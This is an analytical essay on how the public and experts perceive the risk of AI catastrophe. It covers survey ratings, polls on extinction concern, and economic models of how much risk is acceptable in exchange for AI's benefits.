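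Brauner and colleagues worked in the tradition of the psychometric paradigm, but they used a few quick ratings in place of the nine classic scales, which would have made a questionnaire about 71 scenarios very long. Each participant rated 15 randomly chosen scenarios on six-point scales, judging how likely each was to happen, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how negative or positive they considered it overall ("valence" or value). The researchers also asked about harm to society, but dropped those answers because they were almost the same as the answers about personal risk (a correlation of 0.93 among the public). They converted all the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

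The public saw only three of the 71 scenarios as more safe than risky: that AI would be humorous, create valuable art, and keep elderly people in care company as a conversation partner. Their average value rating was positive for 16 scenarios. These are some of the ratings, with the public's first and the experts' second:

| In ten years, AI … | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
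| helps me with my tasks | 39 / 87 | 2 / −35 | 29 / 76 | 18 / 60 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 47 / 79 | 21 / 5 | 32 / 54 | 16 / 61 |
| decides on medical treatments | 30 / 47 | 46 / 13 | 6 / 55 | −15 / 39 |
| decides who gets a large loan | 36 / 68 | 42 / 29 | −13 / 21 | −33 / −17 |
| helps criminals who misuse it | 68 / 91 | 68 / 78 | −27 / −62 | −66 / −92 |
| escapes human control | 18 / −24 | 57 / 44 | −24 / −33 | −46 / −51 |
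| destroys humanity | −20 / −76 | 42 / 31 | −29 / −76 | −43 / −81 |
| *Average of all 71* | 13 / 25 | 35 / 19 | −5 / 15 | −20 / −4 |

These ratings show that people judge different kinds of AI differently. The public rated an AI that humans can no longer control 55 points riskier than one that helps with their tasks. Even within medicine, they saw twice as much risk in AI that decides on treatments as in AI that makes diagnoses, perhaps because they expected a doctor to act on the diagnosis. Asked what AI governance should mainly aim for, 45% of the public chose human control and supervision, while only 13% chose transparency, the second most common answer. This shows that many people want humans to stay in charge, but not how much control they feel they have over the risks they face themselves.

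The public's ratings of extinction are odd. On average, people gave an AI that destroys humanity almost exactly the same risk score as one that decides who gets a large loan. Perhaps they rated the risk of extinction lower because they thought it unlikely, although across all 71 scenarios risk ratings had no clear relationship with likelihood ratings. Even more oddly, they rated an AI that destroys humanity as less useless (−29) on average than one that creates valuable works of art (−38).

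If everyone had marked extinction as completely useless, the average would have been −100. Some participants were probably answering carelessly or misreading the scales, even though Brauner and colleagues had removed people who rushed or failed an attention check. Random answers average 0, the midpoint of the scale, so they make extreme scenarios look less extreme. The survey is therefore much better evidence that people distinguish between uses of AI than of how bad they think extinction would be.

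The experts' ratings of single scenarios are also imprecise. Each of the 119 experts rated 15 scenarios, so any given scenario was rated by only about 25 experts, compared with about 230 members of the public. The answers varied so widely that chance could easily move an average of 25 ratings by 10 points. The difference between the two groups' risk ratings for extinction (42 and 31) may therefore be due to chance, though their likelihood ratings (−20 and −76) almost certainly differ.

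### The weights of risk and benefit

Brauner and colleagues also wanted to know whether people's overall judgments of AI depend more on its risks or its benefits. They used linear regression, which finds the weights that best predict one rating from others:

value = constant + (risk weight × risk) + (benefit weight × benefit)

They did this in two ways. First, they averaged each person's ratings over the 15 scenarios and compared people, to see whether those who think AI is riskier in general also take a more negative view of it. Second, they averaged each scenario's ratings over everyone who rated it and compared scenarios, to see whether people take a more negative view of the scenarios they consider riskier.

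| Analysis | Group | Risk weight | Benefit weight | Variance in value explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing people | Public | −0.361 | +0.703 | 82% |
| Comparing people | Experts | −0.195 | +0.623 | 55% |
| Comparing scenarios | Public | −0.504 | +0.710 | 96% |
| Comparing scenarios | Experts | −0.483 | +0.795 | 92% |

If two members of the public see the same benefit in AI but one rates its risk 10 points higher, the model predicts that this person's value rating will be 3.6 points lower. With risk held equal, a benefit rating 10 points higher raises the predicted value rating by 7.0 points. Benefit thus has about twice the weight of risk among the public and about three times the weight among the experts.

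Brauner and colleagues conclude that the public focuses more on risk than experts do, but this holds only for the comparison between people. An expert who considers AI risky in general is less likely to have a low opinion of it than a member of the public who considers it equally risky. The gap between the two groups' risk weights in this comparison is 0.166, nearly three times its standard error (roughly, the amount by which chance would typically move it). In the comparison between scenarios, experts mark down a risky scenario about as heavily as the public does, and the gap is 0.021, about a third of its standard error.

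It is also unclear how much of the difference between the groups comes from expertise. Brauner and colleagues recruited the experts through their own networks, through email addresses published by journals and conferences, and by asking people to pass the survey on. Of the 119 experts, 62 described themselves as having basic knowledge or being well informed about AI, rather than as experts. The experts' median age was 36.5, against 51 for the public, and older members of the public tended to see slightly more risk and less benefit in AI. Almost four in five of the experts were men, although among the public, gender made no clear difference to how risky or useful people thought AI was.

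### Why the weights do not measure tolerance for catastrophe

A developer could not use these results to show that people care more about AI's benefits than its risks and would therefore accept a small chance of catastrophe. The main reason is that most of the 71 scenarios concern everyday uses of AI, such as teaching, driving and hiring, or gradual changes in society. Only a few resemble the epidemic that might kill a man who never used AI. The weights describe how people judge the whole set, and a set made up mostly of catastrophes might have produced different weights.

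The formula predicts the public's view of extinction quite well. With a constant of 1.4, a risk rating of 42.3 and a benefit rating of −29.4, the predicted value is 1.4 − (0.504 × 42.3) − (0.710 × 29.4), or about −41. The actual rating was −43. But the risk rating for extinction is no higher than the one for loan decisions. A six-point scale cannot capture how much worse extinction is than losing a loan, so the weights cannot show how many loans, or how many cured diseases, would make up for a chance of extinction.

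Participants judged how positive or negative each development would be if it came true. They did not consider a probability of catastrophe, such as one in 10,000, or say whether they would accept such a risk. Someone can think AI diagnosis would be good and still refuse to accept any risk of an epidemic in return for it.

The wording may also partly explain the larger weight for benefit. "Useful" is close in meaning to "positive", and across the scenarios the public's value ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with benefit ratings and −0.80 with risk ratings.

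Members of the public who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit (a correlation of −0.64), as in the experiments on the affect heuristic. The tendency was weaker among the experts (−0.30). Alessandro Gabbiadini and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2024, when they compared how people perceive different applications of AI. People saw less social value in the applications they thought riskier for society. According to Brauner and colleagues' summary of that work, participants saw medical applications as particularly risky.

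The choice of scenarios could exaggerate this opposition, as Brauner and colleagues acknowledge. If the researchers tended to leave out developments that seemed neither risky nor useful, many of those left would be one or the other, and risk and benefit would look more opposed than they are. But this would not explain the pattern among individuals, because participants saw a random selection from the same list.

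Brauner and colleagues' participants seldom rated a scenario as both very useful and very risky. Companies face that combination when they decide whether to release a powerful model, because the same model may help people with their work, diagnose their illnesses and give a terrorist instructions for making a virus. The participants could approve of the first two uses and condemn the third, but a company that releases the model accepts all three.

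## How likely do people think an AI catastrophe is, and how much do they worry about it?

Most Americans are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 38% were very concerned, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

The poll followed weeks of alarming news. On 8 September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. A senior safety researcher then estimated a greater than one in ten chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026).

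This news may well have frightened people, but it is hard to tell how much. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 American adults in the spring, and only 45% were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. Some of the gap between 45% and 73% probably comes from the wording, since AI could threaten humanity without ending it. YouGov also let people answer "not sure", and 18% did. Among the rest, 54% were concerned.

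Answers to other questions show little sign of a sudden change. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. In May, 71% told YouGov (2026) that AI was developing too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported 64% in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Different pollsters often get different results, so this is weak evidence that concern fell and no evidence that it jumped.

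The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44% (YouGov, *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*). In late September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

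People also differ about which catastrophe they fear. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

### Expecting extinction and voting on something else

In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the American magazine The Argument, taken between 29 May and 3 June. 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction likely but didn't name AI as one of their top two issues.

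These figures imply that only about 2% of voters both expected AI to cause extinction and ranked it among their top two issues. That is about 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with roughly 5% of everyone else. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true difference could be slightly larger or zero. Either way, expecting extinction seems to have almost no effect on whether a voter treats AI as a leading issue.

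People can expect an AI catastrophe and still not rank AI among their top issues. A voter who expects AI to wipe out humanity in the next century may still vote based on the price of insulin because she needs insulin this month. She may also doubt that any candidate would do much about AI. Asking people only for their top two issues also can't distinguish someone who ranks AI third from someone who never thinks about it, so the "don't care" in Jain's title overstates what the poll shows.

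Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He compares it with abortion. Polls gave little warning of how badly Republicans would be hurt in 2022 by the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, and opinion moved only once the ruling was gone. If he is right, a serious AI accident could quickly turn AI from a minor political issue into a major one, though a single comparison is weak support for a forecast.

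Another possibility is that some people who call extinction likely do not believe it very firmly. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023), which surveyed 2,444 American adults in April 2023, warned that questions about such an unfamiliar subject may produce "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot. It also estimated that 72% of adults worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives. Expecting AI to do more harm than good in general was more strongly linked to worry than expecting extinction was.

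Everyday worry has probably grown since then. In August 2026, half of Americans said they were worried about AI, as did 48% of those who used it daily, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). But people can worry about AI because of their jobs or their children's homework, so this figure is weak evidence of how many fear a catastrophe.

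A developer could not reasonably treat low priority as consent, because a voter who leaves AI out of her top two issues has not agreed to any level of risk. But when the public does not rank an issue highly, elites and institutions mostly determine policy on it, according to research cited in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025).

### How the question shapes the answer

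Pollsters have asked Americans about extinction from AI in many ways, and the answers range from 4% to 73%:

| When | Question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Is AI the single most likely cause of human extinction? | 4% chose AI | Rethink Priorities |
| April 2023 | How likely is AI to cause extinction in the next 10 years? | 9% at least moderately likely | Rethink Priorities |
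| April 2023 | The same, in the next 50 years? | 22% at least moderately likely | Rethink Priorities |
| Spring 2026 | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 45% very or somewhat concerned | YouGov |
| May–June 2026 | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely | Jain |
| September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll |

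Opinion may have changed between 2023 and 2026, but that cannot explain the differences among the April 2023 results. Extending the period asked about from 10 years to 50 more than doubled the share who thought extinction at least moderately likely. In a 2023 YouGov poll that set no time limit, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. The answer options also differed. Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely", which may have attracted people who would have picked "somewhat likely" from YouGov's list.

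"Somewhat likely" is a loose phrase. In the same YouGov poll, 70% of Americans said that nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 25% said the same of an alien invasion. Many of them probably meant only that they could not rule it out. When Rethink Priorities asked people to choose the single most likely cause of extinction, 42% chose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI. These options overlap, because someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to start a pandemic could reasonably choose either a pandemic or AI.

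Questions about concern are ambiguous in another way. As Rethink Priorities observed, people who say they are "very concerned" about extinction might mean that they think it probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that they feel anxious about it. Someone might be very concerned about a one-in-a-million chance because everyone would die, while a person who thinks extinction likely might have stopped worrying about it years ago. YouGov's figure for concern was almost the same in spring 2026 (45%) as in early 2023 (46%), but people's estimates of the probability could have changed in that time.

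People may worry slightly more when a question names AI. In another survey, YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, without mentioning AI, and 41% were concerned, fewer than when it asked about AI alone. Because AI is a technology, the broader question should have drawn at least as much concern. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it could also arise because the word "AI" brings particular stories to mind.

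### When people have to give a number

A risk threshold requires a probability, which verbal answers do not provide. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It estimated that the median answer across the population was 15%, and that the mean was higher, at 26%, because a minority gave very high numbers. The most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people would say exactly zero.

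These answers are surprisingly high. In Rethink Priorities' previous survey, which used verbal options, an estimated 66% of Americans called extinction from AI "not at all likely". If half the population puts the chance at 15% or more, which is about the chance of rolling a six with one die, at least 16% of people would have to hold both views, since 66% and 50% add up to 116%.

Some of this conflict may be only apparent, because the surveys asked different people about different periods. The earlier one asked about the next 10 and 50 years, and the later one covered more than 75. But the answers differ so much that the format probably explains much of the gap. Rethink Priorities itself cautioned that people who answer with a probability may not fully understand what it implies, and expected their answers to depend heavily on the wording and the options.

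Very small probabilities are especially hard to judge because we learn almost nothing about them from experience. The aviation limit, for example, is one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 1,000 hours a year for 40 years has a one-in-25,000 chance of ever experiencing one. If the aircraft were 100 times more dangerous, the chance would still be only one in 250, and the pilot would almost certainly retire without noticing the difference. Engineers can distinguish the two aircraft only by testing components, analysing designs and pooling records from many flights.

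When people cannot count how often something happens, they tend to judge its likelihood by other clues, such as how easily examples come to mind. Psychologists call this shortcut the availability heuristic. Trippenbach and colleagues use it to explain why news stories about suicides linked to chatbots can make such deaths seem more common than they are. People have no real cases of human extinction to recall, but many films depict it. A vivid film might raise someone's estimate from 1% to 10% without giving them any evidence about the actual risk.

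The percentage scale is another problem, because someone who thinks in whole percentages can go no lower than 1% without saying zero, and 1% is 10,000 times as large as one in a million. Mistakes about very small risks also push the average up, because nobody can give a probability below zero. If 99 people correctly put a risk at one in a million and one person misunderstands the question and answers 50%, the average is about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times too high. The median is still one in a million, so it is usually the better summary.

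Anyone using polls like these to set a numerical limit should therefore be very careful. The answers can't help a regulator choose between one in 10,000 and one in a million, because both would appear as zero or 1%. People also might not stand by a 15% estimate of the chance of extinction if the pollster worded the question differently, so it would be a mistake to infer that they knowingly live with that risk and would therefore accept 1%.

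Pollsters could improve their questions by expressing each probability as a number of events over a period, comparing it with familiar risks, and asking the same people twice in different formats to see whether their answers agree. Rethink Priorities recommends publishing the whole distribution of answers instead of one average. Someone who estimates the probability poorly may still be qualified to judge how much risk would be acceptable, since that is a separate question.

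### Present harms and distant ones

Americans worry more about harms that AI is already causing than about extinction. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 63% were very concerned about misleading fake video and audio, 57% about declining human oversight in decisions and 45% about AI replacing jobs, but only 18% about the end of the human race. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of U.S. jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025.

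Some critics fear that warnings about extinction draw attention away from AI's present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested this idea in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, one group saw headlines warning of an AI catastrophe, a second read about existing harms, including discrimination and misinformation, and a third read about AI's potential benefits.

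Reading headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more afraid of catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. They remained much more worried about problems such as biased decisions and job losses. This is evidence against the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Apparently people do not have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two.

The result applies best to what individuals think just after reading a few headlines. Many of the critics are concerned about institutions, and a parliament with time for only one AI bill this year has to choose which risks to address. The experiments cannot settle that argument, but they suggest that a developer or regulator could ask the public about catastrophic risk without making people indifferent to other risks.

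Worrying about a risk is different from being willing to act on it, and catastrophe is a particularly weak motivator of action. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. The researchers used these choices to calculate a score for each message.

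Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method shows only how messages compare with one another. Every participant had to reject a message in every question, so even someone alarmed by all 18 messages would have marked 15 choices as least compelling. Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say about extinction, and a single message can pull down a theme's average, as an unpopular one did for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public and argue for a focus on everyday harms, so a test by researchers with no campaign in mind would be useful.

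They attribute the poor result to people's reluctance to think about death, difficulty grasping exponential growth and lack of personal experience of such a disaster. These explanations are plausible, but the test did not compare them. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, although they also concern mass death. Perhaps people respond better to messages about a catastrophe when they can picture how it would happen, which would fit Quinnipiac's finding that more respondents fear human misuse of AI than fear autonomous agents.

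### Researchers, experts and the public

AI researchers are much more optimistic about the technology than the public, but the two groups worry about similar things. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) compares answers from 4,260 researchers around the world with 2023 surveys of the British public. Among the researchers, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

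O'Donovan and colleagues also asked the researchers to name their biggest worry about AI. Only 3% gave an answer about existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives.

The 3% figure has the same limitation as The Argument's 6%, since a researcher who thinks extinction has a 5% chance might still name misinformation, which is already happening. The categories also split fears of catastrophe, because "Alignment and control" was a separate category with 4%, and some of the answers about malicious use may have concerned weapons. The researchers answered in June and July 2024, when models were far weaker, and the analysis included only about 4% of those invited. The survey is better evidence of what concerned researchers in 2024 than of how likely they think a catastrophe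 is now.

O'Donovan and colleagues avoided asking for probabilities because they think forecasts hide uncertainty and disagreement. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* did ask for probabilities. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgments separately, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. The 272 participants included academics, policymakers, people who manage AI risk for companies, and staff of government AI safety institutes. They estimated how severe the harm from 24 kinds of AI risk could become between 2025 and 2030.

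On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and governments carried on as they were. If companies and governments instead made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the average estimate was still above 5% for all 24 and above 10% for five, including dangerous capabilities and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks.

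"Catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, which a single severe hurricane can cause, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. A 10% chance of catastrophe in this sense therefore implies a smaller chance of a million deaths and a still smaller chance of extinction. In 2023, Rethink Priorities compared the public's estimates of the chance of extinction with those of prominent figures, which ranged from 2% to more than 90%. A survey of AI researchers had produced a median of around 5–10%, not very far below the public's 15%. By contrast, the German academics in Brauner and colleagues' survey thought extinction much less likely than the public did.

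The Delphi estimates may have some of the same problems as the public's. They are averages, so a few very high answers can raise them considerably. They are also hard to combine. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or about 85%. The risks overlap, so the combined figure implied by the experts' answers is probably lower, but nobody can work it out from the separate estimates. A company that wants to know whether its next system exceeds a limit of one in 10,000 would need a risk model built for that system instead.

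## How much risk of catastrophe would people accept for the benefits of AI?

Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe might still want companies to develop it, because of what it could do for medicine or incomes. To find out, researchers have to ask about the risk and the benefits together. The University of Queensland did this in 2025 with 933 Australians, in its Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA). Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the university, gives these results in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026):

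| Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|
| How safe AI should be | 94% expected it to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation |
| Delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5% | 80% in favour |
| Delaying it by 50 years | A majority in favour |
| Accepting a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and 20 more years of life | Half refused |

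Noetel paraphrases the questions, and their exact wording could greatly affect the answers. For example, someone might accept a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people but not a 1% chance of extinction.

### Is AI thousands of times riskier than flying?

According to Noetel, a passenger on a commercial flight has about a one-in-30-million chance of dying, and such flights kill about 150 people a year. He writes that expert forecasts imply AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than commercial flight, and that AI experts' own forecasts imply it is 30,000 times riskier. He compares the lower figure to five Dreamliners crashing every day. This matches his other figures, since 4,000 times 150 deaths is 600,000 a year, or about five crashes a day with 330 people on each aircraft.

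These are expected deaths, spread over the years in which a catastrophe might happen. Noetel cites forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 but does not show how he derived his ratios from them.

The percentages match the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise held in 2022. It defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Forecasters with strong track records gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing one by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of causing extinction. AI experts put the chances at 12% and 3%.

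These forecasts reproduce both of Noetel's ratios. With a world population of 8 billion, 10% of humanity is 800 million people. The forecasters' figures then imply

(2.13% × 800 million) + (0.38% × 8 billion) ≈ 47 million expected deaths.

Over 75 years, that is about 632,000 deaths a year, or 4,200 times the 150 from flying. The same calculation with the AI experts' figures gives 4.5 million deaths a year, or 30,000 times the number from flying.

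Other reasonable assumptions give very different ratios:

| Forecast | Expected deaths a year | Compared with flying |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by 2030 of killing 1 million people | 20,000 | 130 times |
| 2% chance by 2100 of killing 10% of humanity | 213,000 | 1,400 times |
| Tournament forecasters | 632,000 | 4,200 times |
| 2% chance by 2100 of killing everyone | 2.1 million | 14,000 times |
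| Tournament AI experts | 4.5 million | 30,000 times |
| 10% chance within ten years of killing everyone | 80 million | 530,000 times |

The first row uses the lowest death toll that MIT counted as catastrophic in its survey of experts. The last row uses the senior safety researcher's September 2026 estimate of "greater than" one in ten. Noetel's ratios lie between these extremes, but they depend on forecasts from before ChatGPT existed.

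The exact ratio therefore means little, but it is far above 1 in every row, so AI would fail the aviation standard on any of these forecasts. There is good reason to distrust the forecasts, because nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, whereas airline deaths are a matter of record. But for AI to meet the standard, the forecasts would have to be at least 100 times too high.

The aviation standard is extremely strict when applied to extinction. An expected 150 deaths a year among 8 billion people corresponds to a yearly extinction risk of one in 53 million, or about one in 710,000 over 75 years. A 1% risk is roughly 7,000 times as high, yet only half of the participants refused it when offered large benefits in return. Since 94% expected aviation-level safety, at least 44% expected that standard but did not refuse the 1% risk.

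These people were not necessarily contradicting themselves. They may have thought of aviation safety as a matter of inspections, licences and accident investigations, with no particular death rate in mind. Some may have been thinking of chatbots and medical software when they answered the aviation question. The question also seems to have offered nothing in exchange for lower safety, and most people will ask for a very safe product if they don't have to give anything up for it. The 94% is good evidence that Australians want AI to be very safe, but not that they support a limit of one in 53 million.

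### What would ten years of delay have to cost?

The delay question is more informative because choosing safety means waiting longer for AI's benefits. One way to judge the answers is to count lives. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, cutting its probability from 5% to 0.5% saves 4.5% of 8 billion, or 360 million expected lives. A ten-year delay would have to cause 36 million additional deaths a year to cancel that out.

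About 60 million people die each year from all causes. The delay would therefore lose more lives than it saved only if AI could immediately prevent more than roughly 60% of all deaths. By this count, the 80% who supported the delay were right by a wide margin.

The case for a 50-year delay is much weaker. If it reduces risk by the same amount, the break-even point falls to 7.2 million lives a year. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so an AI that could cure it would save more lives than the delay. The result also depends on what "catastrophe" means. If it means the death of 10% of humanity, the break-even point for a ten-year delay is only 3.6 million lives a year.

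Counting lives gives a death at 90 the same weight as a death at nine. A catastrophe would kill people of all ages, whereas most people whom better medicine could save are old. Suppose each victim of a catastrophe would lose 40 years of life and each patient cured would gain ten. Medicine would then have to save 144 million people a year to balance a ten-year delay, which is more than twice as many as die each year.

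The calculation also ignores future generations, who would never exist if humanity went extinct. People who think this is a great loss would accept a much longer delay. But AI might also relieve pain, raise incomes in poor countries and reduce other dangers, such as natural pandemics, and a count of lives saved by medicine does not fully capture any of these benefits.

The question also told participants that the delay would work. But some countries or companies might carry on, and researchers might not use the extra time well. If there were only a 50% chance of it reducing the risk as promised, the break-even point for a ten-year delay would fall to 18 million lives a year. Someone could therefore support the delay in the survey and reasonably oppose an actual proposal for one.

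The delay would also harm some people and protect others. Someone dying of cancer now would lose the chance of a cure, while most of the people it protected would be healthy. Counting the lives saved and lost cannot settle whether that is fair.

### A model of growth against extinction

Economists have calculated how much risk people should accept if they want to maximise their expected wellbeing. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones of Stanford University imagines an AI that makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society decides how many years to run the AI, then switches it off and keeps the standard of living reached by then.

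Jones compares the gain from one more year of AI, a 10% rise in consumption, with a 1% chance of losing everything. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. The 1% chance is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. The gain is larger, so by this comparison society should run the AI.

As people get richer, however, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, a 1% risk cancels out the benefit of 10% growth, and society should stop. How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called gamma (γ). If consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to half of what it was when γ is 1, a quarter when γ is 2 and an eighth when γ is 3.

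In the table, *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's level, and the formulas follow from Jones's equations:

| γ | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Consumption when society stops | Years of AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln *c* | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7*c* − 1 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5*c*² − 0.5 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

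For γ = 2, society stops when 7*c* − 1 reaches 10, which happens when *c* is 11/7, or about 1.57. At 10% growth, consumption takes about 4.5 years to rise that far. At 1% a year, the chance of extinction over that time is about 4%.

The acceptable risk falls from one in three to one in 50 as γ rises from 1 to 3, even though the AI is equally dangerous and productive in all three cases. The difference comes entirely from how much people value being very rich compared with being moderately rich. When γ is 2, wellbeing can never rise above 7 on a scale where it is 6 today, so even infinite wealth would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction.

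The results are just as sensitive to the level of risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, one year of AI brings 10% growth but carries a risk equivalent to losing 12% of consumption, so society should never use it, whatever γ is. Jones calls his values of 1% and 2% "completely made up". A regulator cannot derive a risk limit from his model, but the model shows which disagreements matter most.

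The prospect of longer lives raises the risk people would accept more than the prospect of more money does, because an extra year of life does not lose its value the way an extra dollar does. If AI also halved death rates, the acceptable risk would rise from 4% to 25% or more, as Jones explained in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* Halving death rates would also save about 30 million people a year, close to the 36 million needed to balance a ten-year delay.

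Half of the Australians refused a much better offer than that, a 1% risk in return for 20 more years of life and a solution to climate change. A 1% risk of dying now shortens the life of someone with 40 years left by 0.4 years on average. To maximise their expected lifespan, this person should accept any risk below one in three, about 33 times the risk in the survey, because a two-thirds chance of living another 60 years also gives an average of 40 years.

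Someone might have good reasons to refuse this gamble. A parent might take a 1% risk with her own life but not with her children's, or think she has no right to take it on behalf of billions of strangers. She might care about future generations, or doubt that ordinary people would get the extra 20 years. Jones's simple model leaves out these concerns because everyone in it has the same income and preferences and receives the same benefits.

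Jones discusses how real people differ in the risk they would accept. An extra thousand dollars is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, so people in poor countries may be more willing to take risks for faster growth. He also told SIEPR that entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. If so, a company that relies on its own judgment will tend to set a higher risk limit than its customers would.

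### Accepting a risk and paying to reduce it

In Jones's first model, society can only take the risk or give up the benefits. He later examines how much society should spend to make AI safer. American regulators commonly value a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's yearly output per person. According to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), avoiding this risk could justify spending 5% of national output each year if the danger is spread over 20 years.

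The right amount also depends on whether spending would reduce the risk. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk, how soon it would arrive and how far money could reduce it. On average, the best level of spending was just over 8% of national output, but in about a third of the simulations it was zero (Gilson, 2026). In those cases, the risk was negligible or the spending would not have reduced it.

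*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives even larger figures, estimating that society should give up at least 70% of its yearly consumption to remove an immediate 10% risk of extinction. This assumes γ = 1, the value at which a one-in-three risk is acceptable in Jones's model. With higher values of γ, society would either choose not to build the AI or give up almost all of its consumption to avoid the danger.

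So even a society that would rather have a dangerous AI than none should be willing to give up a great deal to make it safer. This helps explain why the same Australians were split over a 1% risk but largely agreed on a delay, since the delay question let them keep AI and wait for it to be safer. A developer that reports only that people would accept some risk for AI's benefits leaves out the delay that most of them seem to prefer.

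The estimates all depend on the value of a statistical life, which economists infer largely from what people accept in return for small risks to themselves, such as the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. These data have the same weaknesses as the miners' wages in Starr's work. They also provide little evidence of how people value avoiding extinction. A worker who wants an extra $1,000 to face a one-in-10,000 risk of death would not necessarily accept $10 million to die, or put the same price on everyone's death.

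### Asking about the overall balance

Most pollsters ask simpler questions that don't involve probabilities. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, asked people whether AI's potential benefits to society outweigh its potential risks, or the reverse. In 2024, 45% said the benefits outweigh the risks and 52% said the reverse. By 2026, those figures were 34% and 64%, according to *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026).

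Most of those who chose the risks were probably not thinking of extinction. When the polling company Roy Morgan asked Australians in October 2025 whether AI posed a risk of human extinction in the next two decades, 75% said no. If the two samples held similar views, at least 39% of Australians think both that AI's risks outweigh its benefits and that it poses no risk of human extinction in that time. The Lowy Institute's result therefore shows that pessimism about AI is growing, but not how much risk of catastrophe people would accept.

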